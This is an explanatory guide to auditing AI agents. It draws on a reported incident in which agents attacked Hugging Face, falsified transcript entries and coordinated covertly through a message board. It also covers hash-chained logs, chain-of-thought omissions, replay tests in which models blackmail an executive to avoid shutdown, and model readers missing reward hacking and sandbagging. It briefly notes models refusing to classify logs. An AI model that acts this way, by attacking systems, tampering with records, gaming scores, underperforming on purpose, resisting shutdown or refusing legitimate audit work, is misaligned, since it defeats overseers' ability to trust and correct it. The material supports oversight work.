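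OpenAI then ran a larger check, drawing 2,000 messages and keeping about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of those 300 to an author in the set. This search probably missed some authors too, and METR describes the coverage as roughly 30%.

There may also have been a bias in the other direction, making coverage look better than it was. The investigators judged whether a message was relevant partly from the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read it. If the author's transcript was missing, the message was probably harder to recognise as relevant and so may have been left out of the count.

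For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address and the prefix that agents put on their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, without limiting it to the attack. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that wrote the message, and for six more they found the likely author.

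| Check | Transcripts | Messages | Traced | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' first test | about 285 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | about 285 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger check | about 285 | about 300 | about 75 | 25% | about 20% to 30% |
| Final test: exact action found | about 1,300 | 100 | 93 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
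| Final test: at least a likely author found | about 1,300 | 100 | 99 | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

The last two rows measure different things. The investigators had a transcript from nearly every agent that wrote on the board, but many of the transcripts were incomplete. Some broke off before the agent stopped posting. Others lost a stretch when the agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. One agent reasoned about seeing messages on the board that it had written but did not remember. METR therefore estimates that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, although the agents with transcripts account for well over 95% of it.

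The wider set also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in some joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Someone who carefully read only the smaller set could have written a coherent account that misidentified the main organiser.

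This test could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because both the sample of messages and the final selection of transcripts depended on the board. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, though their scans suggested that this was a small part of the total. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package server. METR's understanding was consistent with that figure, but METR did not check it carefully.

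### The dates OpenAI chose

The 90% figure covers one week. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts come from 7 July or later. Hugging Face corroborates the end date, reporting that it cut off access that day, and the transcripts agree. The start date depends on OpenAI's statement that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June. Checking that statement was out of scope.

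OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers a good deal of activity outside those dates. It dates the first message on an earlier board to 12 May and describes agents taking control of part of the company's infrastructure on 19 July. Nobody outside the company has published a coverage estimate for either period.

An auditor should ask about storage as well as logs, as the case of the earlier board shows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that rebuilding the package server in early July cleared the board as a side effect. But according to the technical report, OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline. The messages from May and June may therefore still exist, and an investigator with a wider remit should ask for them first.

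The agreement also ruled out some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The day before the two sides agreed, METR had published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents. It asked for access that included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of training data and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

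OpenAI deserves some credit for twice inviting back a team that had told it the data were inadequate, and for supplying a final set far better than the first. But the investigators could only request data, not retrieve it themselves. If OpenAI had declined to supply more after the second visit, the public would have had a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators had measured that share, so they would at least have disclosed it.

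### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover those in the time available. Without them, the investigators couldn't tell whether an agent had made a discovery or copied it from the board.

They rebuilt the times from moments when an agent saw a clock, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They spaced the steps evenly between each two such moments. If an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:20, with 40 steps in between, the tenth step would be timed at 14:05. These estimates are wrong when one step takes much longer than the others.

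To test the method, METR and Redwood's team hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the errors were under about 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. The errors were mostly small partly because known times tend to cluster, so most of the trials fell where estimating was easy.

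The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten, the agent had seen a clock, and the rebuilt times were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between clock readings, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This was a better test because it included the harder cases, but 20 actions are too few to reveal rare large errors. METR expects some times near the start or end of a run to be off by hours.

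Whether that is good enough depends on the question. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter when the events span five days, but they can obscure the order in which several agents made similar discoveries on the same afternoon. METR mentions inaccurate times as one possible reason why some agents seem to have found a technique before the agent that made it popular. A method this rough would be useless for the refund agent, because its entire run took less than half a minute.

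### Were the transcripts true?

Agents had falsified small entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict this, concluding that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may have meant something narrower by "affected". Neither report addresses the difference, because they came out on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. METR's finding seems safer to rely on because it concerns specific entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied.

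OpenAI's copy of the message board could be incomplete. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed. But agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. An agent could have deleted messages in between, and a random sample of the copy wouldn't include them. METR thinks this is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it. An earlier copy would have removed this doubt, so an auditor should ask the operator to copy the relevant records on the day she learns of a problem, before anyone has agreed on the scope of the audit.

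### Keeping the log out of reach

An operator that expects an audit can make its records much harder to alter. The simplest protection is to store the log where the agent cannot write to it. During the Hugging Face incident, agents edited some log files they could access, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system for monitoring agents that combines this with *append-only* storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Agents can send events to the log but cannot read it. The design is sensible, but the experiments do not test it because Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with traces.

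These measures protect an entry only after it arrives. An agent that reports its own actions can send a false report or none, so it is better for the payment system to report the payment and the search service to report the search. Even if the airline's agent cannot change the log, the airline's administrators may be able to, in which case the measures give little assurance to an auditor who suspects the airline.

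A complete and unaltered log can also be uninformative. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the records identified browser clicks by the element's number on the page, not by the button's text. Their filter missed two harmful clicks because the records did not show what the agent had clicked.

### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find a second piece of data that matches a given fingerprint.

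In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the refund agent's log, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned page 118, version 5 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent refused claim 58213 | 7c1e | a90b |
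| 3 | Email service sent the refusal letter | a90b | 3d52 |

If H is the hash function, the calculation is:

- h₁ = H(entry 1) = 7c1e
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) = a90b
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) = 3d52

Suppose someone at the airline later changes "version 5" to "version 6" in the first entry, to make it look as if the agent had read the current rules. That entry's fingerprint is now, say, e48f, which no longer matches the 7c1e stored with the second entry. To hide the change, the person must recalculate the second fingerprint and then the third. The chain is then consistent again, but it no longer ends in 3d52.

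The auditor can detect this only if somebody outside the airline already has the original 3d52. Anyone who can rewrite the log can also recalculate every fingerprint in it, so a chain that stays entirely within the airline offers little protection against the airline. The usual solution is to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider learns nothing about the claims from it and needs to store only a few characters.

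The interval between fingerprints matters because it leaves time to alter entries undetected. If the airline sends a fingerprint every midnight, someone can alter the morning's entries at six in the evening, recalculate the chain and send a fingerprint that fits the altered version. The outsider also needs to know how many entries each fingerprint covers. Otherwise, the airline could drop the newest entries and present a shorter chain that is still valid.

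Privacy law can require the airline to erase data such as the passenger's medical certificate. If the log entry contains the certificate itself, erasing it breaks the chain. The airline can avoid this by keeping the certificate elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the log. It should mix a long random number into that fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short item such as a name and check the guess against the fingerprint. Once the airline has erased the certificate and the random number, the chain still works, but the auditor can no longer check what the passenger sent.

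A hash chain shows whether someone changed an entry after it joined the chain, but not whether the entry was true when the system wrote it. If the search tool had returned version 5 and recorded version 6, the false record would have a valid fingerprint and pass every check. The falsified entries in the Hugging Face transcripts were already false when the system recorded them, so a chain would not have exposed them. A chain also contains no sign of an event that nobody logged. An operator can therefore truthfully advertise "tamper-proof" logs that are wrong.

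### Records that someone else keeps

To catch an entry that was false when first written, an auditor needs a record from a different source. OpenAI used such a record to connect its own agents to the attack. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account on the outside service. Neither company could have tailored its records to fit the other's, so the match is strong evidence that both were looking at the same incident.

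The match doesn't show that either company found everything the agents did. Two investigations can agree on three details and both miss a fourth, especially if the agents left no record of it at either company.

The auditor must also check that the records are independent. The airline's refund dashboard may match the agent's log in every case only because it copies its figures from the log. The payment ledger is better, since the agent cannot write to it, but the airline still controls it. The bank's statement is better still because the airline does not control it. If the ledger lists a refund of €410 and the bank has no such payment, the auditor has found an error that no protection on the airline's own logs would have revealed.

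Outside records usually cover only a small part of what the agent did. The bank can confirm that the airline paid nothing on 9 March, but only the search service recorded which version of the page the agent received. There is no second source for the model's stated reason.

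## Testing whether the recorded reasons produced the decision

The trace of claim 58213 includes the model's reasoning: "Certificate arrived 20 days after the flight. The limit is 14 days." If the auditor has established that the trace is complete and unaltered, she knows that the model wrote these sentences, but not that they explain the refusal. A chain of thought can omit things that affected the decision. For example, the passenger's name or frequent-flyer status could have made a refusal more likely without appearing in the reasoning.

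### What models leave out

Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a complete chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

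Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model account for the gap. The judge clearly matters, since a second method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. An auditor therefore shouldn't apply a rate from one of these studies to the refund agent.

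The differences between kinds of hint are more useful to her. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A refund agent will rarely encounter a stolen answer key, but it will often encounter a passenger who claims to be a lawyer, or a note that a colleague has already refused the claim. Models seem least likely to acknowledge ordinary pressures like these.

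Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. The refusal letter is therefore a poor substitute for the reasoning. A summary of the reasoning, which is all that some developers show their customers, may be a poor substitute too, so the auditor should ask for the original text.

An omission doesn't make the stated reason false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that any explanation in words must compress a vast parallel computation, so an explanation that leaves out a hint in these experiments may only be incomplete. An incomplete explanation is still a serious problem for an audit if it omits the passenger's status.

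### Tasks that require the reasoning

A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without any chain of thought, so it may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures in the hint experiments. On this view, the chain of thought becomes informative when the task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to work the problem out in the text.

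METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) takes a similar position. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work. Its experiments suggest that the chain of thought might contain enough information to monitor models in practice.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides good evidence that an agent can depend on its scratchpad. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

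They then tested whether the agent acted on what the reasoning said. They built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When the researchers gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 cases. The reasoning caused the action in those cases, even though the agent's history showed that the file was locked.

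Reasoning can drive an action and still omit something that shaped the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested for this by having Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. For each case, they sampled up to 2,000 answers with the patient's sex in the prompt and up to 2,000 without it. They concluded that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the chains of thought almost never presented it as a factor.

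Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the fault is that the model's reasoning didn't mention it. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and inserted the patient's sex just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the original effect, so most of the influence had worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention sex.

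Bürger and colleagues suspect that a chain of thought reliably reveals an influence only when the model must spend many consecutive steps on it. This seems plausible. To decide a claim with a half-used ticket and a voucher, the refund agent probably has to write out the calculation, so the auditor can learn a lot from reading it. A slight preference for frequent flyers needs no calculation, so it could affect the decision without appearing in the chain of thought. However, all of these experiments used fairly small models, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

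### Replay as a causal test

Reading cannot reveal an influence that left no words behind, but the auditor can look for one by running the agent again. She proceeds as follows:

1. Restart the agent many times from a recorded point, with nothing changed, and count the decisions.
2. Change one input or one sentence of the reasoning, and restart the agent the same number of times.
3. Compare how often each decision results.

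The unchanged replays are essential because an agent whose decisions vary from run to run might have changed its decision anyway. Suppose the agent refuses claim 58213 in 98 of 100 replays with the old page of rules and in 3 of 100 with the new one. An agent relying on a 14-day limit from its training would have kept refusing with the new page, so the old page is by far the best explanation for the refusal.

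To test a sentence of the reasoning, the auditor restarts the agent just before that sentence and lets it write something else. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) used this resampling to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer. A model that loses a sentence often writes the same thought again a few lines later, which weakens the test. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore kept resampling until the thought stayed out of the whole text.

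They applied this to a well-known test in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Anyone who read these traces would probably name self-preservation as the motive.

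Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail traces from each of four models and ran 100 replays per sentence. Sentences about survival usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them barely changed how the models responded. Sentences that planned the threat had larger effects. They don't conclude that self-preservation played no part, since a model may have a tendency that doesn't appear in the trace. But the experiment shows that the most quotable sentence in a trace can be among the least influential on the response.

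How the auditor changes a sentence also matters. When the researchers inserted sentences they had written to discourage blackmail, the effects were small and unstable, because the models often ignored the new text or soon overrode it. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced during resampling worked much better, and some eliminated the blackmail. Mouseli and Moayedi saw something similar with their file agent. Replacing the whole chain of thought often changed the action, but editing only the statements about the lock changed it in just one pair. So if an auditor rewrites one line by hand and sees no effect, that is only weak evidence that the line didn't influence the decision.

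### A passenger's status

Suppose another passenger missed her flight because of a road accident and asks for €640 back. The rules allow a refund if she provides "reasonable proof of an emergency", and she has sent two photographs. The agent refuses, stating that the proof is insufficient. The booking record shows that she has the lowest status in the airline's loyalty programme. The rules give status no role in refunds and the agent's recorded reasoning doesn't mention it, but the auditor suspects that it may have influenced the decision.

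She runs 100 replays with the status shown and 100 with that line removed. The agent refuses 62 times with the status and 31 times without it. The calculation is:

- Difference: 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31
- Standard error: √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) = 0.067
- 95% interval: 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or about 18 to 44 percentage points

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a difference this large. The status line makes the agent refuse this claim more often.

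It is harder to say whether status caused the refusal that the passenger actually received. Bürger and colleagues use a measure from epidemiology called the *excess fraction*, which here is (0.62 − 0.31)/0.62, or 50%. If showing the status removes no other reason to refuse, status influenced at least half of the 62 refusals. The true share could be higher, because status may also have contributed to refusals that would have happened without it. But the auditor cannot tell which refusals status influenced, or whether the passenger's own was one of them. For claim 58213, the same calculation gives (0.98 − 0.03)/0.98, or 97%, which comes close to settling the individual case.

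The test has other limits. All 200 replays use the same claim, so they don't show how the agent treats other passengers. Models can also be very sensitive to wording, which is why Bürger and colleagues reported an effect only when it appeared in more than five cases. Removing the status line makes the booking record look incomplete, and the agent may be reacting to that. The auditor could check by running another 100 replays with the status changed to "Gold", and 100 with the status left in but an irrelevant line removed, such as the passenger's meal choice.

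Equal refusal rates would not have shown that status had no effect on the agent's decisions either, because status might push some runs towards refusal and others towards payment, and the two effects could cancel out.

The auditor must also restart the agent from before it reads the booking record. If she restarts later, the agent continues from reasoning that the status may already have shaped. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 questions on which a professor's hint had made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied part of this text into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times from each cutoff point. The more text they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence containing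 the bias.

They found a similar pattern when a model screened job applicants. They changed only the name on each résumé, to suggest a different sex and ethnicity. Models almost never mention such influences, but the name changed which other remarks this model made about the résumé. Those remarks accounted statistically for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision across eight résumés. An auditor could read such a trace, agree with every remark in it, and still miss the reason the applicant didn't get an interview.

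### Why replays diverge

In the refund example, the agent refused 62 times and paid 38 times with identical inputs. The most obvious cause is random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. A one-word difference early on can lead the agent to run a different search and find a different page.

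Operators can turn this randomness off by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The output should then be identical every time, but it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining differences to how busy the server is.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

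Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the system slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, up from 26.

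Two runs can differ in wording and still reach the same decision, so an auditor also wants to know how often decisions repeat. Ren and colleagues describe a study that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Frontier models were between 50% and 96% repeatable. Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

The other causes of divergence build up over time. The company that hosts the model may update it, with or without notice. By the time of the audit, the booking database may also show that the agent refused the claim, and the search tool may return the corrected page. A replay connected to the live systems would then test a different case. It could also spend real money, since the agent decided to pay in 107 of the 200 replays of the €640 claim.

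### What the operator must store

The auditor can deal with most of these problems if the operator kept the right material when the agent made the decision. An ordinary trace contains some of this material, but replay requires more.

| Cause of divergence | What the operator should keep |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature and other sampling settings, and the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices |
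| Server load | Versions of the hardware and software, with calculations that don't depend on batch size |
| Changed model | The exact version of the model, in a form that still runs |
| Changed agent | The full prompt, the tool descriptions and the code that connects them |
| Changed outside world | Every tool's response, and dated copies of the databases and documents behind the tools |

The recorded responses are enough for an unchanged replay only if the agent makes the same requests. If it searches for "medical emergency refund" instead of "illness refund deadline", the trace contains no response for that search. The auditor then needs a copy of the search index from the day of the original decision, and a simulated payment system that accepts the agent's instructions without paying anyone.

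If another company hosts the model, the airline cannot store it and would need a contract requiring the host to keep the old version available for as long as passengers can complain. Even an auditor working inside the developer may arrive too late, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI when they could not run the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Resampling also takes a lot of computing, which Macar and colleagues name as its main drawback. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues took about 5,000 hours on specialised chips. A few hundred replays of one short refund claim should be practical, but the auditor could not test every sentence in a month's 20,000 traces. She would do better to reserve replay for disputed claims and influences she already suspects.

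An exact replay can instead check whether the supplied model produced the recorded trace. If the operator stored the seed and used calculations that don't depend on server load, one run with unchanged inputs should reproduce the original trace word for word. A mismatch would suggest that someone altered the log or that the operator supplied the wrong model. A match would be strong evidence that the model wrote the recorded reasoning, which auditors otherwise have no second source to confirm. It would not show that the reasoning is complete, because the replay would omit anything the original omitted.

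## Using AI models to read traces, and measuring their errors

Replay works for a few disputed claims, but someone first has to find the claims worth replaying. If a person needs five minutes per trace, reading the airline's 20,000 monthly traces would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for ten people. Investigations of long-running agents involve far more material. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts METR's team had six days to study contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. OpenAI's staff had scanned more than 7 billion logs by early August, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

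Auditors and developers therefore leave most of the reading to AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical for monitoring agents in use. A model reader is cheap and fast, but it makes mistakes, and an auditor needs to know roughly how many to interpret its results.

### How a sweep works

A sweep applies one written question to every trace:

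1. The auditor writes the question, such as "Did the agent refuse this claim under a deadline that was not in force that day?", and supplies anything the reader needs to answer it. In this case, that includes the dated versions of the refund rules.
2. The model reads every trace, in pieces if the trace is long.
3. Where it suspects a problem, it cites the passage, explains what is wrong and rates how serious it is.
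4. People check a sample of the flagged traces and a sample of the unflagged ones.

Although most unflagged traces are fine, the auditor needs to check some of them to find out what the reader missed. Checking the flagged traces can only reveal false alarms.

METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run twelve sweeps over its roughly 1,300 transcripts. For example, the model looked for attempts to deceive humans in one sweep and for agents that thought of warning someone in another. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, traced some of them back to the transcripts, and wrote their conclusions.

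The reader's results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When METR's team asked narrowly about interest in tampering with transcripts, the reader found it in at least 20% of agents. Earlier sweeps gave a figure of around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer. An early sweep for deception completely missed the falsified entries in the transcripts. The team found some during follow-up work and wrote a new question about tampering, which turned up 96 transcripts with falsified entries. That sweep still missed the tampering by the agent that had started the message board.

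### METR's labelled traces

To measure a reader's errors, an auditor needs traces that people have already labelled correctly. METR had been using model readers in its own evaluations without such a set, so it built one. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some problem behaviour. The dataset concentrates on two kinds:

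- *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its scoring in a way the designers did not intend. One agent had to speed up a program that trains a model. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model.
- *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. One agent planned to make reasoning errors and show "increasing frustration" so that it would pass for a weaker model.

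METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having models classify old transcripts. People then reviewed each case. The set leaves out any case that all three methods missed, so it probably has too few subtle ones.

METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it created artificial ones by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made the cases too easy to spot. METR had a second model edit those mentions out, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

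Each reader then scored transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour. The auditor can choose the score at which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad transcripts but raises more false alarms. METR compared readers at a false alarm rate of 5%, which was about as much as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that rate, the best readers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

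A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with METR's prompt almost unchanged. It used two of METR's original readers (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest readers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

The improvement on reward hacking may not come from better models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 scored 98% in the retest, and GPT-5 was already METR's best reader in 2025. With only about 100 natural cases, chance can easily move a result by about six points. METR also published only 7,179 of its transcripts, so the two tests may not have used the same cases.

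### What the sandbagging result means

The 80% figure for sandbagging comes from relatively easy cases. An agent told to underperform tends to write down its plan, and METR's editing removed the mention of the instruction but left the plan. The readers therefore mostly had to notice a model that wrote about wanting to fail, and they still missed about a fifth of the cases. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might not write down a plan. Its transcript could look exactly like that of a weaker model doing its best, and an auditor would have to compare results across many tasks to notice anything odd.

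METR tested part of this by hiding the reasoning from the readers. They still detected about as much reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but clearly less sandbagging. METR concludes that auditors should probably not rely on transcript reading at all to catch sandbagging. That seems right, and the problem may be growing, since AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

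Readers also miss obvious things. In one MALT transcript, an agent that had to make a program run faster changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code called this a "performance trick". The reader, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Auditors therefore still need to check the passage when a reader's explanation is confident.

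Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to classify the logs in Hall and Thompson's test. Safety filters also hindered METR's investigation at first, and OpenAI had to give METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An auditor who expects to read about break-ins should test the model she plans to use before the audit starts.

### When bad traces are rare

How much a 5% false alarm rate matters depends on how many of the traces are bad. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 traces, of which 100 are bad, and a reader that catches 98% of the bad traces and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

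- Bad traces flagged: 0.98 × 100 = 98
- Harmless traces flagged: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
- Share of flags that are right: 98 / (98 + 4,995) = 1.9%

At five minutes per flag, people would spend about 424 hours finding 98 bad traces. But in the part of MALT that people reviewed, about 97% of the same reader's flags would be correct, because 62% of those traces showed some problem behaviour. An auditor can therefore infer very little about the reader's results on real traces from a high share of correct flags on a test set.

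She could have a second model check the flagged traces. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 96 bad traces and about 250 harmless ones would remain, and 28% of the remaining flags would be correct. The gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless trace that one model flags is likely to be flagged by another. For example, both might flag a refund claim that was correctly refused for an unusual reason.

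Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but then the reader misses more bad traces. METR found the threshold hard to fine-tune because many readers gave scores close to 0 or 10 and rarely anything in between. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but they think the models are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

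### Estimating how common a fault is

The flag rate alone is a bad estimate. In the example, the reader flags 5.093% of the traces when only 0.1% are bad. If the auditor knows the reader's error rates, she can correct for them. Let p be the true share of bad traces. Flags come from bad traces that the reader catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = detection rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)

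Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, p = (5.093% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the auditor believes the false alarm rate is 4.9%, she gets (5.093% − 4.9%) / (98% − 4.9%) = 0.21%, about twice the true share. If she believes it is 5.1%, her estimate falls slightly below zero.

Measuring the false alarm rate that precisely isn't practical. To know a rate of 5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, she would need to test the reader on about 182,000 traces known to be harmless, which is more than she set out to examine. With the 1,014 harmless traces that METR reviewed, the margin would be about 1.3 points. The table shows the effect of a one-point error when the true false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 98%.

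| True share of bad traces | Share of flags that are right | Estimate if she assumes 4% false alarms | Estimate if she assumes 6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.2% | below zero |
| 2% | 29% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 11.0% | 9.0% |

Hall and Thompson's optimism about measuring prevalence is therefore justified for common behaviours but not for rare ones, and many serious faults are fairly rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. At that prevalence, an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate can raise the estimate by half or cut it by more than half.

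For rare faults, the auditor would do better to have people check a random sample of the flags. Suppose they check 500 of the 5,093 flags and confirm 10. This suggests about 100 of all the flagged traces are bad, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 185. This estimate doesn't depend on the false alarm rate. To account for bad traces the reader missed, she divides this estimate by the detection rate, which she still has to measure.

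### Planting known bad traces

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to hide traces with known faults among the real ones and count how many the reader flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 90%. The auditor keeps a separate list of the planted traces so that none end up in her findings.

This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose the auditor writes a trace in which the refund agent reasons, "The passenger is entitled to this money, but I will refuse anyway." Almost any reader would flag it. The real fault in claim 58213 was a matter-of-fact statement that the limit was 14 days, which a reader could catch only by comparing it with the current rules. Planted faults that are too easy make the reader seem more accurate than it is, just as easy canary cases make an agent seem better than it is.

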